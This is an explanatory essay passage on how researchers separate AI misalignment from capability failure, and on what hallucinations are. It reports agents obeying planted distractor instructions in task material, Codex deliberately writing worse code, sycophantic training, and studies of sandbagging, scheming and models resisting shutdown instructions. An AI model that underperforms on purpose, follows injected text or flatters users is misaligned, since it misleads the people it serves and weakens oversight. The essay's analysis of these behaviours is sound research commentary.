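A model may have an ability that it doesn't normally show. It counts as able to do something if people can bring the behaviour out with a better prompt, or by fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, as long as the method draws on what the model already has. It also counts as able if it succeeds at another task that it couldn't do without that ability. The researchers offered all this as a sufficient test for misalignment, so a model that doesn't meet it might still be misaligned in some other sense.

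The assistant that tells hopeful customers "sixty" probably meets both conditions. Its answers to neutral questions show that it can output "thirty". To check the other condition, a tester could show it a hopeful customer's message and ask whether that customer wants to know the shop's real limit.

### Good code after good code, bad code after bad

The Codex researchers used HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems with automatic tests. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a single wrong character or a count that is off by one. They then had Codex models of different sizes attempt 158 problems after three examples with correct solutions, after three examples with buggy solutions, and with no examples. In some prompts, they added an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

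The models wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones. The instruction helped a little but didn't close the gap, which was wider for larger models. Even with no examples, the models did significantly worse than after correct ones.

Larger models still wrote more correct code overall, as *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out, but buggy examples made them fall further short of what they could do. Suppose a small model solves 10 percent of the problems after correct examples and 8 percent after buggy ones, while a large model solves 40 percent and 28 percent. The large model is better in both conditions, but its shortfall is 12 points instead of 2. This is probably because buggy code on GitHub is often followed by more buggy code, so a model that is better at predicting code will also be better at continuing in the same poor style.

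Codex's results after correct examples are good evidence that it could write better code, but the evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is much weaker. The researchers assumed that fine-tuning Codex to detect the instruction about correct code would be easy, but didn't report trying it. They also acknowledged that unusual input might make a model perform worse, in which case the bad code would be a capability failure. They thought this was unlikely to matter much because GitHub contains plenty of poor code, so buggy examples weren't unusual input for Codex.

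A later experiment shows how hard it is to rule out inability. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the bug in the half-finished code that the model had to complete, instead of in separate examples. On problems adapted from HumanEval, four models solved between 41 and 55 percent at the first attempt when the code had no potential bug, and between 0.5 and 3.1 percent when it did. In some cases a model's most common completions were the same with and without the bug. This suggests that the model hadn't detected the bug, which is incompetence by the 2021 definition. In other cases the completions changed a lot but still failed.

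The Codex paper predicted that the gap would probably grow if developers made such models larger and trained them for longer. It also suggested remedies, such as filtering buggy code out of the training data and fine-tuning on people's ratings. Developers now fine-tune their models extensively, so the 2021 trend is a poor guide to current coding assistants, though the paper's definition of misalignment has held up better.

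### What newer studies count as misalignment

*No More, No Less* (2026) is close to the 2021 approach because it measures capability and alignment separately. It tests agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The material they work on contains two types of planted instruction. Cues help with the user's task, while distractors ask for something the user never requested. In one task, the agents had to recover missing records from a damaged database, and a distractor told them to save the operating system's kernel version to a file. Three agents used the cue, but only Claude Opus 4.7 ignored the distractor, on the grounds that it hadn't come from the user. Across all tasks, GPT-5.5 was the most capable model but had comparatively low alignment, whereas Claude Opus 4.7's alignment was much closer to its capability.

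Any of these agents could have avoided writing the unwanted file, but it is less clear that they could all tell the user hadn't requested it. One agent that obeyed the distractor wrote in its reasoning that the task "also requires" saving the kernel version, as if the user had asked for it. If that agent can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from other text, its mistake is a capability failure by the 2021 definition. A tester could check this by giving the agent the same material and asking only who had requested what.

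*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) examines how well models identify the task a user has in mind. Capability at the task itself explained 43 percent of the differences between models on a set of professional tasks, and 50 percent on a set of tasks for terminal agents. A component independent of capability explained another 39 percent on both, although the statistical evidence for it was weaker on the professional tasks. The study concludes that task alignment is separate from task capability and needs its own measurements. This seems right, but working out what somebody wants is also an ability, so under the 2021 definition, a model that fails because it lacks that ability is not misaligned.

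*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, counts misalignment whenever a developer visibly has to correct an agent that carried out an instruction wrongly or misread what the developer meant, whether or not the agent was able to do better. An agent that does its best to repair a program and fails is therefore misaligned by this study's definition but incompetent by the Codex paper's, so comparing their rates of "misalignment" tells a reader very little.

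Researchers also differ on how often a model must succeed to count as having an ability. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats a model as able to solve a question if more than half of its sampled answers are right. By that rule, Qwen3-32B answered questions it couldn't solve in 20 percent of cases, and declined questions it could solve in 3.4 percent. An assistant that outputs the right returns limit in four runs out of ten lacks the ability by this standard, but may well have it by the Codex standard, since a better prompt might make it right in all ten.

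### Wrong rewards and wrong lessons

Misalignment can arise because the developer rewards the wrong thing and the model becomes good at it. Codex's training favoured code that resembled the code on GitHub, including its bugs. When OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update that flattered users, it partly rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up.

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and the standard example is a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a network controls a character that starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The objective is correct because it rewards what the researchers wanted.

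During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the network learned to get there competently. When the researchers tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, the character often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The network could still get the character past obstacles, so it hadn't forgotten how to play, but it used its skills to reach the wrong place.

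Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward on every training level, so training favoured neither. Likewise, the two sets of weights for AND gave different answers only once sensors replaced the buttons.

When the researchers varied the training by moving the coin in some levels, the network missed it less often in testing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the network to pursue coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with another method, in which a network trained on the original levels kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without any information about rewards there.

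CoinRun is a clear case of misalignment in the broad sense, since the behaviour serves a goal that the designers didn't intend. Yet it doesn't obviously meet the second condition of the Codex definition, because the network had no way to tell that people wanted the coin rather than the wall. Something similar could happen to the kettle assistant if the right answer pleased the customer in every training conversation. Training would then reward accuracy and pleasing people equally. When a customer hoped the answer was sixty days, the supplier would find out which of the two the model had learned.

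### Consistent errors and scattered errors

If a model's behaviour serves some wrong goal, its errors should resemble one another. The CoinRun character, for example, kept heading for the same wall rather than wandering at random. So researchers can also look for misalignment by running a model many times on the same task and comparing its mistakes.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

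error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose two kettle assistants each answer the same question ten times, and each gets it wrong four times. Assistant A outputs "sixty" all four times. Assistant B outputs "fourteen", "forty-five", "sixty" and "ninety" once each. We can write each answer as a row of five numbers, with a 1 for the limit the assistant gave and a 0 for the others. The right answer has a 1 under "thirty". A has 0.6 under "thirty" and 0.4 under "sixty" on average, so its bias² is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. B has 0.6 under "thirty" and 0.1 under each of the others on average, so its bias²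 is 0.4² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.20.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in ten runs | 4, all "sixty" | 4, all different |
| Total squared error | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bias² | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Error incoherence | 60% | 75% |

The two assistants are wrong equally often, but B's errors are more scattered. A still scores 60 percent, even though its mistakes are identical, because it makes the mistake in some runs and not in others. If it had output "sixty" all ten times, its error incoherence would be 0. (Squared differences are one of three ways in which the researchers measured error. Their main results use another, based on logarithms of probabilities, and the overall patterns were similar.)

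The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family, normally with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included difficult science questions, repairs to real software, and multiple-choice questions, such as whether an AI system would accept being switched off. The clearest result was that errors became more scattered as models reasoned longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the runs on each science question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half had more scattered errors, though both halves were about equally accurate.

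Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were as scattered as those of smaller models, or slightly more so. Averaging the answers from several runs reduced variance, as expected. In theory, averaging ten runs cuts variance to a tenth and leaves bias unchanged. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

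Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is a system that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They think this possibility makes it relatively more important to study badly chosen training objectives.

### Is a consistent error a misaligned one?

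Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper describes failures with a lot of bias as systematic misalignment. The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that a lack of ability can also cause bias, and gives one of the paper's experiments as an example. The researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers took to mean that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. RobertM replies that the smallest networks were biased because they were bad at the task, and that nobody would call them misaligned.

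This objection is correct, and it limits what the measurements can show about misalignment. A kettle assistant that has never been given the returns policy may answer "sixty" every time. All its error is then bias, but the remedy is to give it the policy. A co-author of the paper, replying under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, said the distinction was confusing. The reason given was that a lack of ability can produce a tendency to behave a certain way. That is true, but the Codex test separates the two cases by checking whether a better prompt or a little fine-tuning would bring out the right answer.

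RobertM also complained that "incoherent" suggests a confused reasoner, when the paper measures only the make-up of a model's errors. A very capable model could score as highly incoherent if its few tiny errors were scattered. The authors largely accepted this. They now write "error incoherence", and they revised a blog post that one of them admitted was sloppy in places. They defended the claim that more intelligent systems are often more incoherent in their errors, saying that two of three main comparisons showed it. But those two were the experiment with small networks and a survey of people's opinions about the intelligence and coherence of animals, organisations and AI models, while the comparison that used language models gave the mixed result.

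Even the finding about long reasoning has more than one explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that, for many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long argument can support several. The scatter in answers would then come from the questions rather than from a change in the model as it reasons. The critic accepts that longer reasoning correlates with more scatter, which is still useful to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a long job.

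*The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a way to find the cause of an agent's errors. Suppose an agent processes refunds for two hours and then pays one that the shop's instructions forbid. A tester can rerun the task and repeat the relevant instruction just before the payment. If the agent now refuses, it had lost track of the instruction. If it still pays, the tester can prompt it to look up missing information first, in case it had failed to check. Only errors that remain after both changes suggest that training gave the model the wrong priorities. The critic expects the first change to remove most errors, but hasn't run the tests.

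The other main limit, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that their results don't show how a model errs after training on a bad objective. They can measure bias only where there is a definite right answer, and they think the training objectives in their tasks were reasonably well chosen. When the objective is bad, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve.

### Whose intention?

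All these definitions compare behaviour with what somebody intended. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed, and that people can easily reconstruct it afterwards. Suppose a customer asks for the cheapest kettle and buys the one the assistant recommends, but it breaks within a month. The assistant followed her instruction, but she may now sincerely believe she meant the cheapest *good* kettle. If every outcome people regret counted as evidence of misalignment, the word would mean only that something went wrong.

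Intentions also change while people work. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) tests agents with simulated users who leave things out, express themselves badly and sometimes change their minds partway through a task. Agents matched the user's intent much better when they could ask questions. But asking more questions wasn't always enough, because agents also had to combine the answers into an up-to-date account of what the user wanted.

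The best reply is to set the standard before looking at the outcome. The study of coding sessions partly does this by recording misalignment only where a developer had given an instruction or expressed an intention. A published behaviour document can record a developer's wishes in advance. Some intentions also aren't in serious doubt. Hardly anyone who asks for a function that counts vowels would prefer one that miscounts them, so this objection has little force against the Codex experiment, but it is a more serious problem for the kettle recommendation.

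### The developer's own choices

Calling a model misaligned can also make a company's decision look like a defect in its product. Suppose the shop uses the system prompt to tell the assistant to recommend the most expensive kettle in stock. A customer who wanted impartial advice gets a sales pitch, which is at odds with her intent. But the assistant is doing what the shop told it to do, so retraining the model would be an odd response.

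Training objectives raise the same problem less obviously, and the bias account helps here. Hägele and colleagues divide bias further, into the gap between the behaviour and the training objective, and the gap between the training objective and the one the developer meant to set. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to praise a customer's choice only when it deserves praise, which is in 10 percent of conversations. The reward the developer uses is highest when the assistant gives praise in 70 percent of conversations, and the trained model gives it in 80 percent. Of the 70 points of excess praise, 60 come from the developer's choice of reward and 10 from the model's departure from that reward. Real rewards seldom allow such exact figures, but the division shows that misaligned behaviour can result from the developer's choice of reward.

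The division doesn't help when a company gets what it wanted. If the developer had aimed for 80 percent because flattered customers buy more kettles, the excess would be zero by the developer's own standard, and customers could object to the company's aims. Anyone who calls a model misaligned therefore needs to say whose intention it is misaligned with.

### Motives the evidence may not show

A different worry is that the word "misalignment" encourages people to imagine a mind with plans of its own. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

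In one striking story from that earlier research, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Later, the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In its longest "sentence", of sixteen signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. Nobody had worked out beforehand how often an ape signing more or less at random would produce something impressive.

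Summerfield and colleagues think studies of scheming have similar weaknesses, with too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, and no clear account of what would count as evidence. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the researchers had instructed or trained the models to give wrong answers, so the results could simply reflect models' tendency to follow instructions. In other studies, models told both to pursue a goal at all costs and to shut themselves down sometimes kept pursuing the goal. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict with a model that is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If it wavered between the two, nobody would take that as evidence of a threat to humanity.

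They also object to particular verbs. One paper reported that models "know" when someone is evaluating them, because the models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. But sorting other people's transcripts is different from a model recognising its own situation. They argue that a system deceives only if it misleads someone while holding an accurate representation of the truth. By that standard, an assistant that outputs "sixty" because it lacks the policy isn't deceiving anyone.

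Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several replies. One is that models sometimes write out a plan to deceive in their reasoning before answering. They accept that this is suggestive, but point out that the written reasoning may only partly reflect the process that produces the answer. Another is that a single alarming case is enough if the worst outcome would be a catastrophe. They compare this with a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call might be a mistake, and we would need to see a pattern before accusing the player of cheating. A third reply is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it tends to scheme. They agree that it poses a risk, but of a different order from a model that schemes unprompted, since people can tell a fully compliant model what to do.

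Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of terms for human mental states applies much more to "scheming", "pretending" and "knowing" than to "misalignment" as the Codex researchers defined it. The Codex experiment compared how often the code worked under several conditions, which didn't require assuming anything about what the model wanted. But the Codex paper also says that the model may "deliberately" suggest bad code, and people who retell the result can easily drop the quotation marks. Summerfield and colleagues accept that such terms can reasonably describe a model if the experiment supports them. If an experiment found that the assistant output "thirty" to neutral customers and "sixty" to hopeful ones, it would support describing the assistant as "misaligned with the customer's intent", but not yet as "lying to make a sale".

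### Sorting the cases

Each row of the table describes one pattern of behaviour. "Able" means people could get the wanted behaviour from the model without teaching it anything substantially new.

| Case | Able to do what people wanted? | Able to tell what they wanted? | Are the errors consistent? | Most fitting description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has never had the returns policy and always outputs "sixty" | No | Yes | Yes | Capability failure |
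| The assistant outputs "thirty" to neutral customers and "sixty" to hopeful ones | Yes | Probably | Yes | Misalignment with the customer's intent |
| The assistant is usually right but otherwise names a different limit each time | Yes, in most runs | Yes | No | Unreliability |
| Codex writes worse code after buggy examples | Yes | Assumed, not tested | The drop in quality is, though the bugs may differ | Misalignment, if the assumption holds |
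| The CoinRun character passes the coin and runs to the wall | Yes | No | Yes | Goal misgeneralisation |
| An agent saves a file because of a planted instruction | Yes | Unclear | Not known | Undecided until someone tests whether it can tell who asked |
| An agent forgets an instruction during a long task and obeys it when reminded | Yes, with a reminder | Only with a reminder | Often not | Capability failure |
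| The assistant recommends the dearest kettle because the shop told it to | Yes | Yes, for both shop and customer | Yes | Aligned with the shop, misaligned with the customer |

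## Is a false answer a malfunction or normal operation?

An assistant that was never given the shop's returns policy can't give the real time limit, but it could output "I don't know" instead of "sixty days". Most people call the confident false answer a hallucination, a word researchers originally used for something they wanted computers to do.

### From blurred faces to false citations

Eric Mjolsness introduced the term "hallucination" to computer vision in his 1986 doctoral thesis, and in 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a well-known method for "hallucinating" faces. The purpose of such a program is to add plausible detail that a blurred photograph of a face doesn't contain, based on what faces usually look like.

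In the 2000s, machine translation researchers began to use the word "hallucination" for a kind of failure. Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2015 that a small language model had hallucinated a link in a citation, and in 2021 Meta warned that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, which the company defined as "confident statements that are not true". The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought this sense of the word to the public. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* mentions that Cambridge Dictionary later made "hallucinate" its word of the year.

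Researchers use the word "hallucination" in more than one way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define it as a plausible falsehood, but they note that others use it for any output that the training data or the prompt doesn't support. Suppose an assistant is asked about a policy it doesn't have, outputs "thirty days", and happens to be right. This is a hallucination if the word means unsupported output, but not if it means a falsehood. Researchers also call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. According to *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, no widely accepted measure or dataset covers all these kinds, so two published "hallucination rates" may not measure the same thing.

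### Confabulation, error or bullshit?

Critics of the word "hallucination" point out that a language model doesn't perceive anything, so it can't misperceive. The journalist Benj Edwards suggested "confabulation" instead. In medicine, a person confabulates when they fill a gap in their memory, often caused by brain damage, with false memories that they believe. "Confabulation" describes the gap-filling well, but it implies that the model is remembering when it gives a true answer and doing something different when it gives a false one.

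The computer scientist Mary Shaw prefers to call false answers "errors". She is appalled by the fashion for calling them "hallucinations", partly because the word makes objectively wrong answers sound like harmless quirks. Of the rival names, "error" implies the least, since it means only that the answer is wrong by some standard.

Of the terms for a language model's false answers, "bullshit" implies the most. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, took it from Harry Frankfurt. For Frankfurt, a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. In 2024 the three argued that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, which is text written without concern for truth. They were less sure that it produces "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about the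 speaker's aims.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from being designed to produce convincing text, so it still doesn't intend to convey truths. The paper acknowledges that a rock has no intentions either, but replies that a rock doesn't produce text that looks like assertions.

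A pocket calculator has no intentions, yet nobody calls its output bullshit when it shows 56 for 7 × 8, because engineers designed it to calculate correctly. So the argument that a language model's output is bullshit depends on what developers design and train the model to do, and they now fine-tune models partly to give correct answers. Some writers object to the word "bullshit" itself. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, observes that existing accounts of bullshit are based on the assumption that bullshitters have mental states. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that the label misapplies Frankfurt's idea to something that isn't an agent.

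There is also evidence against the claim that a model's output is indifferent to truth, even without the insult. Kalai and colleagues reprint results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its reinforcement learning. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so if it gives 80 percent to each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them are right. The Glasgow philosophers would reply that good bullshit often contains some truth, and that a bullshitter can do better than chance. That is fair, but a bullshitter's confidence would very rarely be a reliable guide to when to believe him.

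### The same process, true or false

The Glasgow philosophers have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the word "bullshit". They say a false output isn't a departure from how a model usually works, because "the very same process occurs when its outputs happen to be true". The statistician in the kettle example took the same view. If the process is the same, it may seem that nothing has malfunctioned.

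The inference code works the same way whether the answer is true or false, so an engineer who checks the arithmetic behind a false answer will probably find nothing wrong with it. Customers also can't rely on fluency as a sign of truth, because the same process makes both kinds of answer fluent.

Something may have malfunctioned even if a language model produces true and false answers in the same way. A stopped clock does the same thing all day, and it is broken even at the two moments when it shows the right time. The factorial program with the plus sign is closer to a language model. It follows the same instructions whether its answer is right or wrong, and those instructions contain a bug. So the argument counts against a breakdown during a particular answer, but the design or training may still be at fault.

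False answers may also be produced differently from true ones at a level above the arithmetic. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that a Claude model contained circuits that make it decline to answer by default. Other parts of the network suppress these circuits, normally when the model has enough information to answer. Some false answers arose because recognising a person's name suppressed the circuits, even though the model had little other information about that person. This looks much more like an ordinary fault, because a part that should have prevented an answer failed to do so.

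*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) explores a similar mechanism in ten smaller models. As the strength of an adjustment rose from 1 to 3, the "FC rate" (presumably the rate of false commitments, or answers where the model should have abstained) fell in every model. It fell from 38 to 15 percent in a Qwen model but only from 43 to 41 percent in a Gemma model. In most of the ten, a far stronger adjustment brought the rate back to roughly where it had started. If this reading is right, researchers can partly isolate what determines whether a model answers or abstains, but they have not yet found a simple switch for it.

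### Why true training text can lead to false output

Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining, the initial training to predict text, tends to produce a model that outputs falsehoods even if every statement in the training text is true. False answers therefore need not come from false training text.

Their proof compares generating statements with sorting them. Imagine a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half of the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test. We look up the probability it gives to each statement, and count the statement as accepted if the probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

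share of false output ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

This is because a model's probabilities must add up to 100 percent. If the model wrongly accepts a false statement, it gives that statement substantial probability and will sometimes output it. If it wrongly rejects a true statement, the probability that statement should have had goes to other statements, mostly false ones when those greatly outnumber true ones.

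The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of the training distribution that does.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text and, for simplicity, that the model has to output a date. With no evidence favouring any date, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the cutoff is 1/364, and the model rejects every date, including the right one. Since the right date makes up half of the test, the model sorts half of the test wrongly. Nothing lies above the cutoff, so δ is 0. By the formula, at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, of the model's output must be false. The actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7 percent.

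A model could avoid all errors by outputting "I don't know" every time. But that phrase makes up only a small part of the training text, so δ would be large. Pretraining discourages this because it rewards a model for matching the text.

### Facts that appear only once

This reasoning also gives a rough estimate of how often a pretrained model will give false answers. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect at least about 20 percent of the model's answers about birthdays to be false.

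Counting the facts that a model has seen only once is useful because if there are many of them, there are probably many others it hasn't seen at all. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. There is then roughly a 20 percent chance that the next bird will belong to a species she hasn't seen.

The estimate comes from a simplified setting in which no pattern connects one fact with another. The formula also subtracts a correction for sample size, about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion. Capitals of countries appear repeatedly in training text and, as the estimate would suggest, models rarely get them wrong.

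False references to books and articles are harder to explain. They are among the best-known hallucinations, even though people usually mention a publication in several places. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network is a worse way of storing titles than a database. This is consistent with the formula, which gives only a minimum, but it means that rare facts are just one cause of false answers.

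False answers can also arise because models process text as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the question contained all the information needed. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Under the avoidability test, V3's miscount is therefore a better candidate for a malfunction than a wrong answer about someone's birthday when the date was never published.

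### The price of a wrong answer

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues think these answers persist because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined for the preprint, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth could give partial credit, but might score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

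Suppose an assistant gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for abstaining. If it has a 60 percent chance of being right, it earns 0.6 points on average by answering. Even with a 1 percent chance, it scores better on average by answering than by abstaining, as would a student in an exam with the same rules.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. Answering earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the assistant should abstain. In general, with a chance *p* of being right and a penalty *L* for being wrong, answering is worthwhile only if

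*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, which means *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Average score at 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The preprint gives the penalty for a 75 percent threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the journal version.)

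The shop could set the penalty from its own costs. If a right answer saves £2 of staff time and a wrong one costs £6 in refunds and apologies, the penalty is 3. When the assistant is 60 percent likely to be right, answering loses the shop an average of £1.20, so the assistant should pass the customer to a member of staff.

This view leads Kalai and colleagues to propose keeping the existing benchmark questions and stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each one, which they call an open rubric. A tester can then ask the same question with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 and see whether the model abstains more often as the penalty rises. Someone who regards hallucination as a mysterious defect will want a separate benchmark that counts hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues expect such a benchmark to have little influence while all the others reward guessing.

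### Counting wrong answers separately

For the journal version, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four models with 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They also tested a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The percentages below are calculated from the scores they reported when the questions didn't mention any penalty, and may be off by about a point because of rounding.

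| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check | No answer, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two-thirds, but it also lowered the share of right answers for every model. A developer who looked only at that share would reject the check. If each wrong answer loses a point, the check improves every model's score, and Claude Opus 4.5 without the check moves from last place to second. The researchers used default settings and didn't intend a controlled comparison of the four models. The table also shows a weakness in calling all of a model's output "bullshit", since the label doesn't distinguish a model that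 abstains on 1 percent of questions from one that abstains on 33 percent.

Stating the penalty in the question helped, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 at a penalty of 1. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. A penalty only helps if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. An assistant that is 80 percent confident in answers that are right only 40 percent of the time will keep answering at a penalty of 3 and lose an average of 1.4 points per answer.

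Some developers and testers now distinguish wrong answers from abstentions when they report results. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, publishes a hallucination rate alongside accuracy on its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 reached 57 percent accuracy on the benchmark in April 2026, the highest so far, with a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 39 percent of all questions.

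### How good is the explanation?

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that the idea isn't new. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that penalties for wrong answers are an old technique, and some school exams have used them. They mainly add the proof about pretraining and the proposal to state the penalty within mainstream tests.

A more serious limitation is that the paper proves much less about why false answers persist than about how they arise. Its proof applies to pretrained models. Simple arithmetic shows that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but how much this grading has affected the models people use is an empirical question. The experiment didn't test whether training a model on tests that penalise wrong answers would make it produce fewer falsehoods. Developers also have other reasons to favour confident answers,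 such as users who like them, and they don't have to choose models by their accuracy scores.

The experiment also made the check look slightly better than it was. When the stated penalty was 0, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which was sensible because the instructions said to guess. The finding that the check improves scores at every penalty therefore covers two different procedures.

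Kalai and colleagues acknowledge further limits. People rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, so a model has to infer that a wrong lift capacity matters more than a wrong acronym. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained also leaves no room for a useful hedge, such as "It's usually thirty days, but check your receipt."

### Is some false output unavoidable?

Several mathematical results seem to show that language models will always produce some falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2024 paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gives one such result. Work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, and by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Ziwei Xu and colleagues also argue that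 hallucination is inevitable. More generally, no computer can solve every problem quickly enough to be useful.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The preprint describes a system that never hallucinates, which has a question-and-answer database and a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. But Live in the Future reports that the journal version explains why GPT-5.5's result was "structurally inevitable", which is nearly the opposite of what Kalai and colleagues conclude.

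The database is compatible with the mathematical results because it doesn't meet their conditions. It isn't calibrated to ordinary text, and the answers it can produce fall far short of the full range of valid ones. So false output is unavoidable only for a model that must match its training text, answer every question or be able to produce every true statement.

The shop doesn't need all of that for returns. If the policy and the document search are reliable, an assistant can avoid ever giving a false return limit by passing the customer to a member of staff whenever it can't find the limit. That assistant would be much less useful to a customer who asks which kettle would suit her mother, because the policy doesn't cover that, and any assistant that answers such questions will sometimes be wrong.

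## Do the words change how people judge a system and whom they hold responsible?

It may be true that any assistant that gives advice will sometimes be wrong, but saying so can also help a supplier avoid blame when a customer loses money by following that advice. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem in ordinary software in a 1996 essay, arguing that talk of bugs was eroding accountability. If people accept that every large program has bugs, they may stop asking who is responsible for a particular one.

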